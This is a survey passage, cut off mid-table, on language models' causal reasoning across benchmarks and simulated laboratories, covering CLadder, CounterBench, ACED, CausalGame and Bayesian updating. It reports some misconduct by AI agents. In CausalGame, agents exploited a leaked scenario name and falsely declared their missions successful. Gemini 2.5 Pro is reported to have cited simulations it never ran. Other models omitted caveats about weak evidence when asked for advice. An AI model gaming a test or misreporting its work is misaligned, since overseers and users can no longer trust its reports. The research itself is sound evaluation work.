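Jin and colleagues also created CLadder, the best-known test of this kind. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program chooses a causal graph of yes-or-no variables with probabilities attached, and a question about association, intervention or counterfactuals. It calculates the correct answer from the graph and uses a template to write the problem in English.

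*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) gives an example in which talent and effort both affect whether a student gets into an elite institution. Among the students admitted, the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66, and the question is whether talent affects being hard-working. The correct answer is no. Admission is a collider, so a less talented student who got in probably worked harder. In one trial, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered yes, then changed its answer after a second model pointed out the mistake.

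Some versions of the questions use invented words or absurd causes, such as an effect of ear shape on tar in the lungs, so that remembered facts don't help. GPT-4 originally scored 70.4% overall and 62.1% on counterfactuals, where guessing would give about 50%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) tested a range of OpenAI's models on 9,866 newly generated questions.

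| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the original questions with invented words (94.1%) and on those that contradict common sense (95.2%). It cannot have answered these by reciting facts about the world, so the simplest version of the parrot argument fails for this test. But a model can also get answers right by learning patterns in how the questions are written.

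### What a random forest can do

Clarke and colleagues found many such patterns. Many CLadder questions ask whether a treatment would make an outcome more or less likely. One can answer nearly all of these by comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when it contains five more numbers. The same rule would give the wrong answer for the overall recovery rates in the headache table. The official answer to a collider question is always "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y and always "yes" if it asks whether X does *not* affect Y.

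To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It scored 87% using features such as the length of the question, the first two numbers and the presence of certain words, with no description of the causal graph.

Newer language models may have learned these patterns too, because CLadder has been public since 2023 and is widely copied online. Four smaller models that had probably not seen it scored between 52% and 64%. Each scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after training on 16,000. Clarke and colleagues conclude that exposure to CLadder and its surface patterns is the most likely explanation for the leading models' high scores.

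Their own results by type of question fit that explanation only in part.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 69.7% |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0% | 88.3% |
| Average effect | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Back-door adjustment | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 93.4% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned the surface patterns, it should have done best on collider questions, where one trivial rule is always right, but it did worst on them. It did very well on deterministic counterfactuals, where the forest did no better than chance. Exposure during training also does not easily explain why GPT-5.5 improves by 13 points when it reasons before answering, since its training is the same either way. None of this proves that a language model reasons causally, because it could have learned subtler patterns than the forest's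 features capture. The forest's 87% shows that a high score is possible without causal reasoning, but not that the language models got their scores that way.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background and the description of the causal graph from the questions, and the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In principle, nobody can calculate the answer without the graph, but models may be able to infer it from the rest of the question. For example, a question that lists recovery rates separately for mild and severe headaches suggests that severity matters. Still, a test on which models do almost as well without the graph cannot show that they use it.

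Next, Clarke and colleagues removed the first number, the second number or all the numbers. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above 50%. Some of that margin is legitimate, because one can answer collider questions, such as the one about talent and hard work, without knowing the correlation. But collider questions make up only 4% of the set, so they cannot account for much of the margin.

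Deleting a single word or part of a word could greatly change GPT-5.2's accuracy. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but was wrong nearly every time after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered an almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%. Such small changes would not affect a person who had understood the problem so much. Some newer models in the study, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher than GPT-5.2 overall and may be less sensitive to these changes.

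Other work suggests that some scores on CLadder are too low. When researchers ask a model to write out the formula for an effect, they usually compare it with an official formula, though different formulas can be equivalent. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) describes a program that accepts any formula it can derive from the official one in under 20 steps, using the do-calculus and the rules of probability. For every model, the program found more correct answers than exact matching or GPT-4o as a judge did. It does not show how a model arrived at its formula.

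### Nuv, Druk and Wrox

If the models had learned to reason about causes, they should also do well on similar questions from another source. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented events, half with the answer yes and half no. In one of them, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The *absence* of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The model must say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee.

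Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. The correct answer is yes. One model drew the graph correctly but concluded that Plog would not occur without Druk, and answered no. Two doctoral students trained in causal inference scored 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

Clarke and colleagues gave CounterBench to nine OpenAI models and settings and asked for one-word answers. The scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.2%, no better than guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not carry over to other causal questions.

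That reading is doubtful, because their random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench. Surface features therefore predict that benchmark's answers too, so a lack of causal reasoning cannot explain why the language models scored 50%. The forest's success is puzzling, because it scored at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most like CounterBench's.

Chen and colleagues had already found that scores depend heavily on the prompt. When they asked the questions directly, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%. Some models gave the same answer to every question of a given type, which guarantees a score of 50%. With a prompt that set out the steps, showed worked examples and told the model to check its work, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%.

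Asking for one word may have stopped some models from working through the steps, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% even when it could reason first. It would be odd for that model to fail completely at tracing a chain of invented events when it gets 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right and the much older GPT-4o can do the task with guidance. Something about the format probably misled every model. For example, they may not have known how to treat events that a question does not mention, which the worked examples show. Running the newer models with the longer prompt would be a simple way to find out. Until then, their scores on CounterBench are weak evidence about whether they can reason about causes.

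### Questions without a single right answer

Counterfactual questions in history or policy, unlike those in CLadder and CounterBench, are not self-contained. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. The score combines how clearly an answer supports each causal link it draws with how well it covers a checklist of mechanisms and constraints. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. GPT-5.4 judged the answers and might favour the style of its own model family, which makes the ranking less certain.

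Models also tend to rely on what they have learned when a premise contradicts it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with their existing knowledge, and treated conflicting premises as the harder case. This tendency fits the parrot argument better than the results with invented words do, because invented words have no real-world meaning for a model to rely on.

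### Choosing a study design

Social scientists rarely start with a causal graph. They have to decide what to compare and which assumptions they can defend. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using 744 published policy studies. Unlike in tests where the model gathers its own data, here the model reads about a policy and its setting, then proposes a method, variables, comparison groups and controls. A grading program scores the proposal from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the published design. Because a model may have read the older papers, the main results use only the 74 published in 2025.

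The best single model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578. Splitting the work among several agents, including one that criticised the design, raised this to 0.665. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places with a policy to the change in places without it. Always choosing this method would have matched 57% of the published choices, but GPT-5.1 scored only 49.3% on choosing the method.

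The scores are low partly because of how answers are marked. Two economists studying the same policy might choose different but sound methods, and a grader that is given only the published method will mark the other down. The test also covers only the design of a study, so it doesn't measure whether a model would carry out the analysis correctly. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

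### Advice and summaries

A model that can recognise a confounder may still fail to mention it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, June 2026) gave four models six scenarios in which a company's use of AI correlated with some business outcome, but the evidence was too weak to show that one caused the other. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the 480 prompts asked for an academic assessment and half for practical advice. An answer counted as cautious if it declined to draw the causal conclusion and explained why.

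| Prompt | Cautious answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Academic assessment | 91.7% to 100% |
| Practical advice | 6.7% to 18.3% |
| Practical advice, then a request to reconsider | 71.4% to 100% |

Only 1 answer in 200 was cautious when the practical prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a justification. The request to reconsider, a single sentence asking the model to look again "from the perspective of causal relationships", was enough to bring the caution back, so the models evidently could recognise the problem but did not raise it. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful encourages them to give people the plan they asked for.

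An incautious answer can still be sound advice. Hill thought that slight evidence could justify a cheap precaution, and a manager can reasonably try something before anyone has proved that it works. But she needs to know that the evidence is weak to decide how much to spend, and the models' answers usually omitted this. All six scenarios concern companies adopting AI, so the percentages might differ in medicine or public policy.

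A prompt that makes a model more cautious could also make it doubt good evidence. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 5,147 cases that can detect this. Some cases describe sound designs, such as a randomised trial or a lottery, and others contain traps such as confounding or reverse causation. In the cases designed to test refusal, a model gets credit for refusing to endorse a claim only if it names the missing information, so "more research is needed" is not enough. Another part of the test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Geng and colleagues found that some models rejected valid claims and some gave way under pressure. Zhao and colleagues report a similar split when models read a passage and judge whether one event caused another. GPT models tended to see causes that were not there, while Alibaba's Qwen models often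 claimed to lack information that the passage contained.

People also overstate causes, and language models learn from their writing. In October 2026, the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* described a study led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr, who used language models to examine almost 200,000 social science articles. They found causal language in 46% of the articles they reviewed. These were cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time and so can seldom establish what causes what. This overstatement has grown substantially over the past two decades.

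An AI summary may correct the overstatement or worsen it, depending on the prompt. With certain prompts, the summaries overstated causes less often than the articles' abstracts did. When the researchers asked for a simpler version or for the practical implications, the models often made correlations sound even more causal. These are probably the most common requests from readers without scientific training, who are also the least likely to notice the change.

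## Simulated laboratories in which language models choose the experiments

Questions in CLadder and CounterBench include all the information a model needs to answer them, whereas a scientist usually has to decide what evidence to collect. To test how well a language model agent makes such decisions, researchers place it in a simulated laboratory. The agent requests an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next experiment. A program calculates each result from a structural causal model that the agent cannot see.

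In most of these laboratories, the program draws a new causal model at random for every trial. Radiation might heat a crystal in one trial and do nothing to it in the next. The agent cannot have read the answer during its training, because that causal model did not exist yet. General knowledge of how to run experiments still helps, but that is the skill the trials are meant to test. The researchers know the hidden causal model, so they can calculate the correct answer exactly, including the results of experiments the agent never ran.

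### Four objects and a machine

The simplest laboratory of this kind comes from research on children. In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the "blicket detector", a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes a version in which two of four objects are blickets. Under an "or" rule, either blicket alone switches the machine on, while an "and" rule requires both to be on the machine together.

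An "and" rule takes longer to discover than an "or" rule. Suppose a player knows that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D are blickets. Six possible pairs and two possible rules make 12 possibilities. She puts A on the machine alone. If the machine switches on, the rule must be "or" and the other blicket is B, C or D, so three possibilities remain. If it stays off, nine remain: all six pairs under the "and" rule, and the three pairs without A under the "or" rule. Under an "and" rule no single object switches the machine on, so she learns little until she tests objects together.

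Christopher Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that preschool children infer "and" rules, which require objects to work together, more readily than adults, who tend to assume that each object works alone. The adults in that study watched tests someone else had chosen. In another experiment, Lucas found that people can learn both kinds of rule by running their own tests. Children also explored "and" machines without special difficulty in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), averaging about 12.4 actions under either rule.

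Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (June 2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measured how much it helps adults to choose their own tests. They divided 306 people into three equal groups. The first group ran its own tests, and each person in the second watched the tests of someone in the first. People in the third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead of their own. Half of each group faced an "and" rule, with these results:

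| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw another person's results | 12% | 57% |

The watchers saw the same evidence as the people they watched, so the first group's advantage must come from choosing the tests. A test is probably most useful to the person whose question it answers. Proposing tests did not help the third group, perhaps because their own plans made it harder to follow results that answered someone else's question. Guessing would give 6% for the objects and 50% for the rule, so this group learned very little.

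Samiei and colleagues gave the same task to six language models, which also chose their own tests. The table shows the number of trials in which a person or model found both the objects and the rule.

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
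| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on "and" rules, but they defined the best explorers as people with perfect scores, whom no model could have beaten. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it solved an "and" machine it needed slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). Newer models have since overtaken all six.

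People who failed tended to stop testing too soon. Adults facing an "and" rule ran 9.6 tests on average, but those who solved it ran 11.2, which implies that the others stopped after about six.

### Predicting a crystal's frequency

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026), in *CausaLab*, built a laboratory with three to seven variables. The agent receives records of a few crystals, which list properties such as temperature and conductivity along with each crystal's resonance frequency. It can then adjust the properties of one crystal and see how the others respond. Finally, it must predict the frequency of a different crystal, whose other properties it can see, and state the causal graph. The same equations govern every crystal in a trial. For example, they might be:

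frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity

temperature = base value + 3 × radiation

An agent that knows only the first equation, and so only part of the network, can still predict the second crystal's frequency perfectly from its temperature and conductivity. It needs both equations to work out how increasing the radiation would change the frequency.

Yang and colleagues score the graph with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of the true arrows that the agent found:

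F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect graph has an F1 of 1. If a network has nine arrows and the agent draws three of them and no others, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. F1 is lower than the ordinary average of precision and recall, 0.67, because it is closer to the smaller of the two.

GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning, had these results on networks of six variables:

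| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 5 records, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

GPT-5.2 drew no wrong arrows when it used only records, but it left out two-thirds of the true ones. It identified the direct causes of frequency in every trial, which is all the prediction requires. Leaving out the other arrows may have been sensible, because observation often cannot determine which way an arrow points. GPT-5.2 recovered far more of the network when it combined records with interventions. Its predictions were somewhat worse, but chance could explain the drop from 92% to 80%, because each row covers only 50 networks.

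The low F1 from interventions alone is harder to explain, because each intervention returns a full set of measurements, so 20 interventions should reveal more about the network than 20 records do. Yang and colleagues think agents can use interventions well only after observation has narrowed the possibilities.

They also gave the weaker GPT-5-mini a series of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On networks of four variables, its correct predictions of the frequency rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 for finding the network fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

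Many agents stopped before using all the interventions they were allowed. GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused, whether it succeeded or failed. In the failed trials, its final equations often contradicted measurements it had already collected, so more data would not necessarily have helped. When Yang and colleagues added a step that compared the equations with the data before the agent answered, its success rate on four-variable networks rose from 48% to 60%. This result is promising, but the increase was only six successes in 50 trials and could be due to chance.

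### Repairing a greenhouse

In a harder test, the agent must find out what has gone wrong in a system and repair it. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) simulates production systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, in which a hidden cause has reduced output. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 readings. The agent has 15 experiments, in which it can set any combination of controls and see the results for 400 fresh units. It can also measure the system as it is currently running and write code to analyse the data.

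In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day when it should run about 26 times. This prevents the plants from absorbing nutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because a difference between groups of plants, which the agent cannot see, affects both of them and the yield. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week. The agent can't work out any of this from knowledge of real greenhouses, because the program assigns the causal role of each control at random.

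The researchers score a repair by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

benefit = (output after the repair − output before) / (output after the best repair − output before).

A repair passes if its benefit is at least 0.9. If the best possible yield in the greenhouse is 1,040 grams, the agent's repair must reach 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the fault by naming a reading that reveals the hidden cause, listing the readings that correlate with the output only through confounding, and stating which way each effective control acts.

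On average over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra both repaired and explained 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%. Scores varied widely between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems.

Each system contains one of nine causal structures, chosen to mislead anyone who picks a repair from correlations without testing it. The table gives the percentage of systems repaired, with or without a correct explanation.

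| What misleads the agent | What the repair requires | Astra | Sol | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded reading looks like the cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| The records leave out some cases | Relying on experiments instead | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounding reverses a correlation | Moving a control the opposite way | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| The cause is hidden and only one setting affects it | Finding that setting and the right dose | 83 | 61 | 65 |
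| A control improves the reported output but not the real one | Ignoring that control | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Too much of a remedy is as bad as too little | Trying several doses | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combining them | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Removing both | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating only the first, and removing a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

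The columns for the two GPT models are based on 18 attempts per structure, so 6% is a single success and many of the smaller differences may be chance. Opus attempted 60 systems of each kind. The failures in the last two rows are too consistent to be chance. When two faults both contribute to a problem, agents rarely recommend a remedy for both. In three systems, Opus identified exactly which subgroup to treat but left out the remedy for the other cause.

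### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade any combination of controls, so Chen and colleagues could check how far each investigation got. The figures below show the percentage of systems in which the agent reached each stage during each model's first run.

| | Tested an effective control on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the fault |
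|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Average of all 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found an effective control. Their failed repairs usually had the wrong dose or lacked a second control. Opus more often failed earlier because it either never tested an effective control alone or moved it only in the harmful direction. Agents that had run a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so the difficulty was mostly in finding one. Agents correctly explained only 55% of the working repairs.

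A simple procedure without a language model repaired 51% of the systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. The procedure takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. Using the PC algorithm to choose which controls to test gave 46%. On the full set of 540 systems, choosing controls and doses at random repaired 8%.

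The procedure works because it uses correlations only to decide what to test. If confounding has reversed a correlation, testing the control in both directions exposes the mistake. But the procedure repaired none of the systems with two independent causes or a subgroup that needs separate treatment, and it explains faults poorly.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because the procedure keeps all its data, while an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes unless it writes code to reread the earlier data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, it repaired 65% of the systems in one run and both repaired and explained 56%. The full history didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus did better with more experiments, repairing and explaining 17% of the systems with 15 experiments and 30% with 30.

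### When someone else supplies the question

A second part of ACED gives the agent the causal question, such as whether one variable affects another, and four turns to collect data and answer. Of 17 models, nine got at least 96% of these questions right with at least one of the agent designs tested. Their knowledge of the subject cannot explain this, since models that answered without data scored about 50%. Replacing the variables' names with meaningless labels also barely changed how well Opus guessed.

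Gemini 3.1 Pro answered up to 100% of the stated questions but repaired almost nothing, so it could evidently use an experiment once it had a specific question. The GPT-6 models did best on repairs, but their highest scores on the stated questions were 94% and 92%, and with one agent design they scored below 70%. Answering causal questions and choosing which ones to investigate are therefore at least partly separate abilities.

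### Drones that survive without an antenna

In ACED and CausaLab, the agent can at least see the variable it wants to predict, or something close to it. *CausalGame*, by a different team (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), gives the agent misleading records. The agent designs a drone by choosing how much armour to give each part. It can fly 200 drones in up to ten batches, and then submits one design for a final flight of 1,000 drones.

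In six of the 14 scenarios, an undamaged antenna sends out signals that raise the probability of enemy detection by 75 percentage points. If a storm destroys the antenna, the drone becomes much harder to detect. Storms occur on 80% of flights, so the best design leaves the antenna without armour. But the agent's historical records mostly cover drones that survived, and in these records more antenna armour seems to go with better survival. An agent can discover the problem by testing a design itself. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the archive contains only survivors, so the standard design appears to survive every time, but when the agent flies it again, only 40% of the drones come back.

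The researchers used the hidden causal model to calculate the design with the highest expected survival, then checked it with simulated flights. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score of the 30 models they tested:

| Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | Calculated optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Six with the antenna problem | 79% | about 82% |
| Six with hidden radio interference | 70% | about 80% |
| Interference, with changed conditions in the final flight | 31% | about 80% |
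| Noisy weather data, with changed conditions in the final flight | 27% | about 78% |
| Average of all 14 | 68% | 78% to 85% |

Opus 4.5 did better in most scenarios than its average suggests. It came close to the optimum with the antenna, and the two scenarios with changed conditions account for much of the remaining gap. In the weather scenario, storms are common while the agent experiments but rare in the final flight, which reverses the best choice of armour. The published instructions don't mention this change, so an agent could hardly have prepared for it. Scores can also exceed the calculated optimum. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 93% in one antenna scenario, so better designs than the calculated one must exist there.

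Misleading records made the task harder. When the researchers gave agents a balanced sample instead, average survival rose from 64% to 73%. More reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.5, which scored between 65% and 68% at all three reasoning levels tested.

Agents that found good designs seldom explained well why they worked. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the agent's final report. This percentage is rough, because the language models that graded the reports agreed only moderately on this part. But it is consistent with the results from CausaLab and ACED, where agents also found answers that worked without identifying the whole mechanism.

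Unlike the other laboratories, CausalGame uses fixed scenarios. Its software at first let agents find each scenario's hidden name, which could reveal the trap. Agents from 13 models repeated the name in 20% to 62% of their reports, and survival in those trials was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers removed the name. The published scores come from the corrected version.

Agents also judged their own success poorly. In 39 sessions, they announced success with designs that fell clearly short of the target. One agent, running on GLM-4.7, declared its mission complete before seeing the final survival rate. The target was 75%, but only 50.1% of its drones survived.

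## How causal beliefs are revised

Some agents in the simulated laboratories gave final answers that contradicted their own measurements. How much a measurement should change someone's belief depends on what they believed beforehand and how well each rival explanation predicted the measurement. Bayes' rule combines the two.

### Two genes and five cells

Suppose biologists have recorded thousands of cells in which two genes, X and Y, are each active half the time. In 80% of the cells, the genes are either both active or both inactive. Suppose also that only two causal graphs are possible, X → Y and Y → X. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between them after new data:

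P(X→Y | data) / P(Y→X | data) = [P(X→Y) / P(Y→X)] × [P(data | X→Y) / P(data | Y→X)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing the data, and the second is the probability of the data under one graph divided by its probability under the other. With more than two graphs, we multiply each graph's earlier probability by the probability of the data under that graph, then rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

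| | Probability under X → Y | Probability under Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cell with both genes active | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Untreated cell with only X active | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Y active after biologists switch X on | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y inactive after biologists switch X on | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two graphs are Markov equivalent and give every kind of untreated cell the same probability. Odds that started even therefore stay even, however many records the biologists collect. Now they switch X on in five cells and find Y active in four. Each cell with Y active multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the cell with Y inactive multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the odds in favour of X → Y are

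1.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 to 1,

or a probability of 72%. A biologist who had thought Y → X nine times as likely would still favour it, by about 3.4 to 1. If X really does activate Y, it takes about 16 treated cells to turn even odds into 20 to 1.

The untreated cells were still useful because they showed that Y is normally active in only half of all cells. Without them, nobody could rule out that four out of five was its usual rate. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 recovered more of the network in CausaLab when it had both records and interventions.

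Bayes' rule compares only the graphs on the list, and a graph that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. If a third gene activates both X and Y, switching X on leaves Y active half the time, just as under Y → X. The results from the five cells therefore fit both graphs equally well, and the biologists would have to switch Y on to tell them apart. Ten variables allow more than four billion billion graphs, so researchers usually restrict the list or sample from it.

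### Choosing the next experiment

The same probabilities can guide the choice of experiment. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing the one with the highest expected information gain. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for even odds between two graphs and 0 for certainty. The expected information gain of an experiment is

EIG = H(beliefs now) − average H(beliefs after the result),

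where the average weights each possible result by its current probability.

Before the biologists treat any cells, they expect Y to be active in the first treated cell with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 65%. That result would raise the probability of X → Y to 62% and leave an entropy of 0.96 bits. If Y were inactive, the probability would fall to 29% and the entropy to 0.86 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 0.93 bits, so treating one cell gains about 0.07 bits on average, while recording another untreated cell gains nothing.

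The rule doesn't account for the cost of an experiment or for anything beyond the next step. It also depends on the experimenter's current beliefs, so someone who updates them badly will then choose worse experiments.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose instead that Y was active in only one of the five treated cells. If the treatment switched X on, this result makes Y → X about 24 times as likely as X → Y.

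The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a hypothesis in physics makes predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that at least one of these is false, but not which one. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

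Bayes' rule can divide the blame if we put a probability on the auxiliary assumption. Say there is a 10% chance that a bad batch of reagent left X unchanged in all five cells, in which case Y is active half the time under either graph. Then

P(result | X→Y) = 0.9 × 0.0013 + 0.1 × 0.0313 ≈ 0.0043,

while P(result | Y→X) is 0.0313 whether or not the reagent worked. The odds against X → Y fall from 24 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A biologist who was certain of X → Y from the start would now think there was a 73% chance that the batch was bad. A colleague who started with even odds would put it at 18%. They can settle this disagreement by measuring X in the treated cells.

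Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Medical researchers faced a similar choice when the hormone trial contradicted the claim that hormones protect the heart.

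### When the prompt supplies the probabilities

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether language models can apply Bayes' rule. In their main task, a model must work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to, using up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the distributions that determine how probable each result is for each class. The researchers compare the model's probabilities with the exact posterior.

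Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 and two versions of Gemma 4 first answered without reasoning. Their probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When the Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 could reason first, their posteriors were nearly exact, and the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

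In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities of the results, so a program has to estimate them by simulation. The researchers gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. Without a way to run code, it identified the need for a simulation, but its probabilities were far off. Some answers used crude approximations, and others reported the output of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

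Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% with critics. In separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were inconsistent in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4's in one out of 30. An agent that spreads a project over many conversations therefore needs a written record of its current probabilities.

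### Evidence that did not change the diagnosis

Scientists rarely have a table of how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (November 2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave agents a simulated organism with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run 31 experiments, which is enough to test every gene once. It then had to name the fault before it could attempt a repair. These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty:

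| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

As in ACED, agents often repaired systems they could not explain, because changing a gene further along the chain can make up for the fault.

The researchers knew the hidden network, so they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from others that produce the same symptoms. For 43 of the 60 organisms in the full study, at least one rival fault fitted the symptoms and some available experiment could rule it out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but only 30% of those sessions ended with the correct diagnosis. In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways.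 All three results favoured the true fault, but the agent ran 14 more experiments and still concluded that G008 was at fault.

To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues took one session's record for each of the 43 organisms and showed the same records to all seven models with different amounts of help. Nearly all the records came from Opus 4.6.

| Help given with the record | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
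|---|---|
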